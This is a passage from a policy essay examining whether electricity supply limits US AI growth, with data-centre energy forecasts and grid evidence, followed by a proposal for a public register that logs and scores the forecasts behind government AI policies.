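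CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* makes the claim most directly, describing electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. If that is right, we should see data centres opening late for lack of power, companies holding chips they can't switch on, and developers building more in countries with spare power. China is the usual comparison. Fortune (2025) quotes an analyst who toured Chinese AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". The action plan's energy passages contain no figures or deadlines.

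Two other documents from that month do include forecasts with dates. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) forecast that the US AI industry would "require at least 50 gigawatts" of electric capacity by 2028. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The word "require" makes this forecast hard to score. If the industry has only 30 gigawatts in 2028, Anthropic could say that the industry required 50 and that the shortage held it back.

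The Department of Energy (2025) warned that blackouts could increase 100-fold in 2030 if reliable power plants keep closing and companies don't build enough new ones. According to *DOE*, a summary of the report by the energy supplier ENGIE Resources, the forecast assumes the closure of 104 gigawatts of plants and 50 gigawatts of extra demand from data centres. The department can use its emergency powers to order plants to stay open, and an executive order of April 2025 told it to use the report to guide emergency action. If enough plants stay open, the forecast is void because its condition was not met.

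The blackout forecast also partly conflicts with the claim that power will limit AI. Blackouts become more likely if new data centres connect to the grid and overload it, but data centres that can't connect add no demand to it. A government could reasonably worry about both outcomes, though evidence for one is partly evidence against the other.

### The 1999 forecast of half the grid

One earlier forecast about computers and electricity has a known outcome. In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, which *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints. They calculated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. Mills's longer report, written for a group with coal-industry funding, estimated that the Internet used about 8% of US electricity in 1998 and the whole digital economy 13%.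 Huber and Mills predicted that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within ten years. The state energy officials' association NASEO includes this prediction in its slides on bad forecasts.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory responded that December in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999). They replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data where they could, and found some of his figures more than ten times too high. Their corrections cut his estimate of the Internet's share of US electricity from 8% to roughly 1%. This also made the forecast much less plausible, because reaching 50% in ten years would require that share to grow by 48% a year instead of 20%.

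The original numbers spread anyway. In a later rebuttal, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory complained that Mills's analysis had "achieved the status of conventional wisdom" despite the efforts of the lab's researchers.

By 2010 data centres used about 2% of US electricity. Huber and Mills had forecast 50% for the whole digital economy, including desktop computers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the forecast was wrong under any sensible definition, because the rest of the digital economy would have had to use another 48% to make it right.

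This doesn't mean that today's forecasts are too high. Slides from the Berkeley laboratory's lead researcher, posted by the Environmental Law Institute, show that data-centre demand was nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 and then roughly tripled by 2023. A forecast that extended the flat trend would have been far too low. Jonathan Koomey, a critic of the 1999 figures, wrote in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that people wrongly believed computers' power use was growing at incredible rates. He later co-wrote the Berkeley report that documented the growth due to AI.

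### Projections for 2028 and 2030

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The ends of the 2028 range come from setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest value or every one to its highest. Neither end has a probability attached, so the range isn't a confidence interval.

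The laboratory published an update in June 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). In simplified form, its model is

E = U × 8,760 × Σ (Nᵢ × Wᵢ)

Here E is a year's electricity use, Nᵢ is the number of machines of type i in operation, Wᵢ is their average power, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and U adds the energy for cooling and the rest of the building. The researchers estimate Nᵢ from shipments. Wᵢ depends partly on how heavily the machines are used. If AI servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle than the researchers assumed, the forecast for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh.

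Smith and colleagues compare their forecast with those of the International Energy Agency (IEA) and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Other publications forecast power capacity instead, including *Power for AI* from the research firm BloombergNEF (Kou and Limandibhratha) and *What you need to know about AI energy use* from Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026).

| Forecast | What it covers | Amount |
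|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues | All US data centres | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres | 464 TWh in 2028, 649 TWh (521–843) in 2030 |
| IEA, 2025 | All US data centres | About 430 TWh in 2030 |
| EPRI, 2026 | All US data centres | 390–800 TWh in 2030 |
| Kou and Limandibhratha | All US data centres | 78 gigawatts in 2035 |
| Anthropic | US AI only | At least 50 gigawatts by 2028 |
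| Ostrovsky | US AI only | Up to 100 gigawatts by 2030 |

Even the highest figure for 2030, 843 TWh, is 15% of US electricity, less than a third of the share Huber and Mills expected two decades earlier. The IEA used much the same method as the laboratory, so the gap between 430 and 649 TWh comes mainly from different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

The units cause confusion too. Dividing 649 TWh by the hours in a year gives an average of 74 gigawatts. But data centres use only about half the grid capacity they reserve, so Smith and colleagues convert the same forecast to 148 gigawatts of grid connections. A question worded only as "gigawatts of data-centre demand" could resolve either way, depending on which measure is used.

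### Demand so far

Smith and colleagues estimate 2024 consumption at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier report's projection. They treat 2024 as the last historical year because their main shipment data ended in the third quarter of 2025. Growth at a constant rate from 192 TWh to their 2028 figure would mean about 240 TWh in 2025 and 300 TWh in 2026, but those are interpolations, not measurements.

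Other evidence suggests that growth was fast through 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and that the record for the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI had put US capacity at about 5 gigawatts, assuming that the United States had half the world's total. The same assumption gives about 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025, so either the earlier estimate was too low or capacity grew very quickly. Neither explanation suggests that a lack of power had stopped the growth by then.

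The 192 TWh figure can't show whether chips are idle for lack of power. The researchers infer the number of running machines from shipments, so their model would generally count a chip in a warehouse as in use. They also left grid limits out of their scenarios. A scorer would need electricity meter readings or counts of chips installed and running.

### Grid queues and late data centres

The best evidence that power limits AI growth is the wait for a grid connection, which Rabobank puts at 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build a data centre. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, finds that the grid's spare capacity, meaning dependable supply minus peak demand and required reserves, will run out by 2027. Companies are adding about 15 gigawatts of dependable supply a year, while data centres are adding 21 gigawatts of demand in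 2026. Gas turbines and the large transformers that power plants need now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the country already has the electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. The grid is built to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at the right times, the equivalent of shutting down for about 22 hours a year. He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

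Evidence of data centre delays is weaker than the headlines suggested. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that about half of the US data centres due to open that year would be delayed or cancelled, a claim that *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) repeated. In the underlying data, 12 gigawatts were due in 2026 and only about 5 were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) that two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that the 12 gigawatts included projects with no realistic chance of opening in 2026.

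The share of capacity that is late depends on which projects are counted. If 6 of the 12 gigawatts on the list are late, the share is 50%, but it falls to 29% if another 9 gigawatts missing from the list open on time. Announced projects are an especially poor base for the calculation. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator had received requests to connect 410 gigawatts of large new loads, nearly five times the highest demand the state has ever had.

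Some delays are real, but not all of them are due to power. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace one in New Jersey to late equipment and slow installation. The delay at an Oracle campus in New Mexico does involve power. The campus was going to generate its own electricity from gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029 instead of 2027.

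### Building a power plant next door

Developers who can't wait for the grid are building their own generators, usually gas-fired. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Its availability is the main reason to think that electricity is an expensive input rather than a limit on AI growth.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a power plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with a gross margin of at least 90%. At that rate, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. The revenue figure is probably a best case, but a tenth of it would still cover the plant's cost in about 200 days. Ostrovsky also expects that supply will "probably" keep up, because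 energy is cheap compared with the chips. He points out that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days with gas turbines.

Spending is consistent with this view. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. This suggests that the companies expect to have enough power to run their chips, although a company can order chips long before it knows when its power will arrive.

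So far, though, on-site power is mostly on order. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count 75 gigawatts of binding orders but expect only about 3 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity to be running on it by the end of 2026, compared with the 21 gigawatts of data centres added that year. Most new data centres still rely on spare grid capacity, which SemiAnalysis expects to run out in 2027. It expects on-site plants to power well over half of new data centres from 2028, though it sells data to companies in this market and so has some interest in the market's growth. Latitude Media quotes a lower McKinsey estimate of 25 to 33% of the demand added through 2030. Some data centres have been able to avoid grid limits by paying for on-site power, but there is not yet evidence that most can.

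### A question that separates a limit from a cost

Total electricity use can't settle the dispute, because what people observe is

Q = min(D, S)

where Q is the power that data centres use, D is the amount developers want at the going price, and S is the amount they can get. If Q turns out low in 2028, power may have been scarce or developers may have wanted less of it. The question has to establish which one was smaller.

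If a gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year, each month of delay loses a developer about $8 billion in revenue, more than the whole power plant costs. The developer would pay almost anything for faster power, so if it has chips and customers and still waits, the obstacle isn't the price. Power is therefore a binding limit in a given year if developers with chips and customers can't get it that year at any realistic price, and an expensive input if they can get it on time by paying more.

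| What happens to data centres due in 2027 | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| They open on time and power costs about the same | Power isn't scarce |
| They open on time but developers pay much more for power | Power is an expensive input |
| They open late, with chips and customers waiting | Power is a binding limit, if it caused the delay |
| They open late because chips or customers are missing | Something else is the limit |

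A forecast question could read: "Take all US data centres of at least 100 megawatts that are under construction on 1 January 2027, have a customer and chips on order, and are due to open in 2027. On 30 June 2028, will more than a quarter of their planned capacity be unused for lack of power, although the chips are ready?" The list has to be fixed at the start so nobody can change the result by adding speculative projects later. "Ready" should include chips that the maker could ship, because a developer without power will often postpone delivery or send the chips elsewhere.

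Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres by satellite, could compile the list and settle the question, using company filings and utility records to identify the causes. Identifying causes is the weak point, because a developer that has mismanaged its construction would rather blame the utility. A second question should be whether on-site plants ordered in 2027 cost more than $7.5 billion per gigawatt, 50% more than now. If the answer to the first question was no and the answer to the second was yes, that would mean power was expensive but was not limiting AI growth.

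Testing the forecast that growth will move abroad requires a separate question about the US share of the world's AI computing power. Carnegie put that share at almost three-quarters in May 2025, while Epoch assumed half for its projection, so the question has to specify a single measure. A falling share would still be weak evidence that electricity is limiting US growth, because other countries have their own reasons to build data centres.

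Whether electricity limits AI growth may also change from year to year. Turbines ordered in 2026 should arrive by 2030, so a lack of power could limit growth in 2027 but only add to its cost by 2030. Faster permits for gas pipelines and on-site plants could help ease a shortage in 2027, but a new power station that takes five years to build would come too late.

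## How a register of policy forecasts could work

The question about idle data centres required deciding which projects to count, what "ready" means and who judges why a site is late. A register would need somebody to make such decisions for every policy, before anyone knows the outcome. Three groups have proposed ways to bring forecasting into US policymaking, and they differ most on who should be in charge.

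### Who should run it

Ciocca and colleagues, at Perry World House, wrote for the intelligence agencies just after the National Intelligence Council announced a new pilot of a crowd forecasting platform. They warned that a platform isn't enough, because the agencies also have to decide how to present forecasts to policymakers.

The Federation of American Scientists would give the job to a federally funded outside research centre, such as one run by MITRE or RAND. Officials from bodies like the National Security Council would help write the questions. The Federation wants the forecasts to complement traditional analysis.

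Spokojny, of the foreign-policy think tank fp21, doubts that outside forecasts will change many decisions, because officials can quote the ones they like and ignore the rest. He describes a more ambitious model in which the policymaking team states its goals as outcomes that can be checked, ranks them, breaks each policy option into steps and sends every step to forecasters. He considers this unworkable for now because it would take too many staff and too much reorganisation.

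A register is modest in scope, since it only logs the predictions behind policies that governments have already announced. An outside body is a better host than the agency that administers a policy, because the agency has a stake in how the forecasts turn out. The host needs enough money set aside to keep the register running until the last forecast comes due. RAND's platform, which the Federation named as a candidate, has since closed.

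### Extracting the questions and fixing the wording

Two people should separately read each policy document and list the predictions it depends on, then compare their lists. Stastny and Lehner got about 2.4 forecasts from each intelligence report. At that rate, 100 AI policy documents would yield about 240 forecasts.

The staff should finalize the question's wording before the policy has had time to work, perhaps within 60 days of publication. If someone finds a flaw later, the staff can add a corrected question, but the original should stay in the log.

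The policy's authors know what they meant, so the register should give them two weeks to comment on a question's wording and print their objections beside it, but it should not let them block the question. Requiring their approval would make it harder for them to disown the question later, but authors with a veto would probably let through only safe questions. For example, BIS could easily accept "Will Chinese firms make fewer than 100 million AI chips in 2027?", because nobody expects them to make that many.

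The staff can also screen out questions on which both sides expect the same answer by asking a few supporters and critics of the policy for their probabilities. Suppose supporters say 0.8 and critics say 0.4. A "yes" is twice as likely if the supporters are right (0.8/0.4), and a "no" is three times as likely if the critics are right (0.6/0.2). If both sides say 0.99, the answer won't help show which side is right, so the question isn't worth logging.

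### Who supplies the probabilities

The people who wrote the policy should have the first chance to give a probability, although resistance within US intelligence to scoring individuals suggests that most will decline. If they do, the entry can list their forecast as "none given" alongside forecasts from specialists, experienced generalists and AI systems.

All forecasts in the register should give numbers. *Value of Precision* reports that rounding numerical forecasts to match common probability words consistently made them less accurate, and not only for extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

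AI systems would make it easy to forecast hundreds of questions and update the forecasts every week. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

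In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters found that leading AI agents made their main strategic errors when judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would carry out their stated plans. Forecasts of H200 sales to China depended on this kind of judgment about Beijing.

Rare events are another weak point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models on simulated worlds, which researchers can replay 1,000 times from the same starting point to count how often something happens. In a city simulator, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings, so the models might do better with more reasoning. Even so, readers would need to check an AI system's record on rare events before taking its 10% forecast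 of a catastrophe at face value.

### How wrong forecasts of AI progress have been

Human forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, who expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but language models could do so roughly three years earlier. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier penalty was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, so the superforecasters' good general record didn't help much here.

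*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario against the events of 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, a change predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. For a policy with a three-year horizon, that is a fairly small error.

The 2016 survey also shows how much wording matters. The researchers' median forecast was 45 years for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but about 120 years for machines being able to take over every occupation, although the first would seem to imply the second. A register that asked only one of these questions would have missed the 75-year gap and recorded the answer as a belief about technology, without showing how much it depended on wording.

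Ranges can be too narrow as well. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. When Lee and colleagues asked AI models to forecast a strategy game 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time. The models also set their upper limits too low when forecasting historical US measles data. Forecasts of training compute or chip output, which also tend to grow by multiples, may well have the same problem.

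### Settling questions when the evidence is secret

Two judges should separately decide the outcome of each question using the named source, and publish their reasons, including any disagreement. Neither should have a role in the policy or a forecast on the question.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle for questions such as Huawei's chip output or the training compute of leading models. An agency can't publish a forecast that would reveal what its spies know.

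An agency that can't publish a forecast could still seal it. The agency would write the forecast in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The file should include some random text so that outsiders can't guess the forecast by hashing every likely number. Years later, the agency could release the file, and anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. An inspector with clearance could score the forecasts that have to stay secret. But an agency could seal many forecasts and release only the accurate ones, so the register should list every sealed file and report how many the agency never opened.

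For public questions, the source should be public even if a secret one is better. If the agency thinks the public source is wrong, it can add a dissent.

### A sample entry

The entry below concerns BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. The threshold, dates, probabilities and BIS's silence are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | BIS rule on remote access to AI chips, November 2026 |
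| Stated reason | To stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries |
| Implicit forecast | Losing rented chips will slow Chinese AI developers |
| Condition | The rule stays in force throughout 2027. Otherwise the question is void |
| Forecast question | On 31 December 2027, will the best Chinese model score lower than the best American model available on 31 March 2027? |
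| Terms | A Chinese model is one whose developer has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Only publicly available models count |
| Answer the rationale needs | Yes |
| Source that settles it | Epoch AI's capabilities index, as it stands on 31 March 2028 |
| Substitute source | METR's time horizons for the same models |
| Wording fixed | 15 January 2027 |
| BIS's comments | None received |
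| Probabilities on 15 January 2027 | BIS: none given. Specialists: 0.35. Crowd: 0.25. AI system: 0.20 |
| Smallest extra lag that would justify the rule | BIS has not stated one |
| Companion question | Will Chinese firms use less than half as much rented foreign computing power in December 2027 as in December 2026? |
| Outcome | Open |

A "yes" would mean the best Chinese model was more than nine months behind, a visible slowdown from the lag of several months that Brookings reported in June 2026. The companion question would help explain a "no". If Chinese firms rented far fewer chips and still kept up, they hadn't needed the rented chips much. If they rented as many as before, the rule had failed to stop the rentals. The companion question would be hard to settle, though, because the answer depends on figures from cloud companies.

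Another objection is that a policy can be wise even if its forecast fails. The row about the smallest useful lag allows for this. Suppose BIS had said that the rule would be worthwhile if it added at least two months to the lag, and had forecast six. If the rule added three, the forecast would have been poor but the decision sound, as with the American brake light whose benefits regulators had greatly overestimated. BIS would have to state the two-month minimum in advance, because officials who choose the figure afterwards can make any result look good enough.

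Some policies work like insurance. A legislator who gives a disaster a 5% chance and funds a precaution hasn't made a mistake if no disaster happens. The register should record the 5% forecast and score it along with many similar ones. The absence of a disaster should not be used to judge the law.

The public log should keep every earlier probability with its date, along with void questions and the judges' reasons. It should include scores for groups of forecasters, and individuals should be able to choose whether to publish their own.

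### Forecasting a policy's effect

Even a perfect forecast on the sample question wouldn't show what the rule achieved. Forecasting the outcome both with and without the rule wouldn't show this either, because only the forecast for the option the government chooses can be scored.

The forecasts for adopted policies also give a biased picture. Suppose an agency compares two options that would each delay a rival by ten months, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be four months too high or four too low. If the agency picks the option with the longer forecast delay, that forecast will be too high three times in four and will average 12 months. The actual delay will therefore fall two months short of the forecast on average, even though the forecasters had no bias. Users of a register that scores only adopted policies should expect some shortfall of this kind.

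The difference between conditional forecasts made with and without a policy often isn't the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a US mask mandate. A government is most likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe mandates save lives.

The same thing can happen with chips. In this invented example, tighter controls always cut China's chance of catching up by ten percentage points, but Washington is more likely to tighten them if China is progressing quickly.

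| Chinese progress | Chance of this | Chance that Washington tightens | China catches up if it tightens | China catches up if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Slow | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

If Washington tightens controls, progress is probably fast, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If it doesn't, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%. Anyone who subtracts the second from the first will conclude that tighter controls help China by 14 percentage points.

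Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then can't infer anything about Chinese progress from Washington's decision. The forecasts in the example become 30% with tighter controls and 40% without them, and the difference correctly measures the effect of the controls.

Forecasts can also change policy, as the Department of Energy's blackout warning would if it kept old power plants open. The entry should state which policies the forecast assumes, and the judges should void the forecast if those policies change. This is fair to the forecaster, but it may leave the most influential warnings without a score.

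For modelled projections, part of the lost evidence can sometimes be recovered. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) separates two reasons why a projection misses: the assumed scenario didn't happen, or the model was miscalibrated. The second matters more when deciding whether to trust the model again, but measuring it requires estimating how the model would have performed if the assumed scenario had happened.

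Comparing places with different rules can provide better evidence. Karger and colleagues cite a study that did this for COVID-19 measures in 114 parts of Europe. Researchers could also compare US states with different rules on data-centre permits. They can't do this for chip controls on China, because no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

### Reciprocal scoring

Asking directly for the policy's effect makes accuracy hard to reward, because no outcome will ever settle the question. Karger and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate panels. Each forecaster predicts the other panel's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is.

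Why would this produce honest answers? In a simplified version of their model, a forecaster who reports f wants to minimise

a(f − θ)² + b(f − m)²

Here θ is the unknown truth, m is the other panel's answer, a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and b is how much the prize matters. If x is the forecaster's best estimate of θ and y is what the forecaster expects the other panel to say, the best report is

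f = (ax + by) / (a + b)

A forecaster who thinks the other panel is competent and unbiased has no reason to expect its answer to differ from x, so y equals x and an honest report serves the forecaster best. But if the forecaster thinks the other panel is ten points too optimistic about chip controls, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best report is eight points above x.

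Forecasters could also agree, and collect the prize, without doing any research if they all answered zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this breaks down if all the forecasters know that at least one of them will do serious research, and all believe that serious research leads to the same answer. That belief is reasonable for next month's oil price but much less so for chip controls, on which specialists have disagreed for four years.

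The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about quantities such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, with answers due on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The table gives each group's median error relative to the average of the unscored group, so a more negative number is better.

| How the group was scored | Best single estimate | Whole range of estimates |
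|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Against a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the outcome on single estimates. It did slightly worse on whole ranges, and the difference was statistically significant. Both scored groups beat the unscored one. The experiment shows that people will try as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict the outcome, at least on questions due within a month. It couldn't test whether the panel is right about a policy's effect.

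In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on 13 possible US responses to COVID-19 (11 single policies and two bundles). Two panels, with 22 experienced forecasters in the final sample, estimated deaths with and without each policy. The forecasters expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, more than 40,000. They expected a mask mandate alone to prevent about 30,000 and a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost none that year.

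The panels ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low value of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, they were judging a stricter order than most places adopted.

The panels agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. Their median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. An error in the baseline may not change how policies rank, but if a mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, the error also distorts the estimate of lives saved.

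In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. For the BIS rule, a register could publish two panels' estimates of the lag with and without the rule, as long as it labels the difference as expert opinion and never records it as an outcome.

### FOCUS and practice in simulated worlds

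IARPA's programme *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* studied counterfactual claims about the past, which IARPA says are very often the basis for the lessons people draw after a failure. Nobody can rerun history to check such claims, so hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations instead. IARPA credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but doesn't say by how much.

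*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded contest that was probably part of FOCUS. Teams of three spent 12 hours analysing "what if" questions about simulated games. Each member worked out the causes and made a forecast, then revised it after talking to the others. The best way to combine the answers was to include each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final one, which cut the error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people whose teammates were confident in them made the result worse. The differences are small, but they are a reason for a register to keep early forecasts and ignore reputations.

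Lee and colleagues used simulations to study where conditional forecasts go wrong. They asked AI models for forecasts about a strategy game, revealed one true fact about the game's future, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Their average error was 0.119, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores zero. A forecaster who started with the true odds and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from poor estimates of what usually happens in the game, which suggests that a register's panels should agree on a baseline before they discuss a policy's effect.

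A register could use such simulations to choose its panels, because the true effect of an intervention can be measured in a simulation. But nobody has a simulation of the chip industry that both sides of the argument would trust, and people who do well at a strategy game may not be good at forecasting the effects of export controls.

### Will anyone use the forecasts?

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports strong evidence that some methods improve forecasts, though it calls much of the research immature. Better forecasts may still change nothing. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, argues that this has already happened in AI policy, where sophisticated forecasts of AI progress sit beside policy work that hardly uses them. He says that advocates in 2023 failed to allow for the growing imprecision of compute thresholds, which contributed to the veto of California's SB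 1047.

Leicht blames a shortage of people who turn forecasts into political strategy. Opportunities to pass AI laws open suddenly, for example after a serious case of misuse, and close soon after, so advocates have to prepare before they know which one will come. He wants each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would ally with unions now, and might become almost irrelevant if misuse came first. He accepts that risk because he expects groups that hedge to lack credibility on any issue when the opportunity to act on it comes.

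Such bets would make a register more useful. A group whose future depends on one prediction has a strong incentive to explain away evidence against it, so its funders need an outside record to tell whether the bet is failing. Leicht's complaint also applies to the register, since it would give officials more forecasts that they can ignore.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests letting policymakers request forecasts, including them in regular briefings, and reviewing how they influenced decisions. The review would show whether Leicht's complaint still held. If no official had cited an entry after two or three years, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

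The people most likely to read the register are probably those conducting reviews that the law already requires, such as California's review of the definitions in SB 53. Staff working on that review in 2027 could use a dated forecast of how many dangerous models would fall below the compute threshold.
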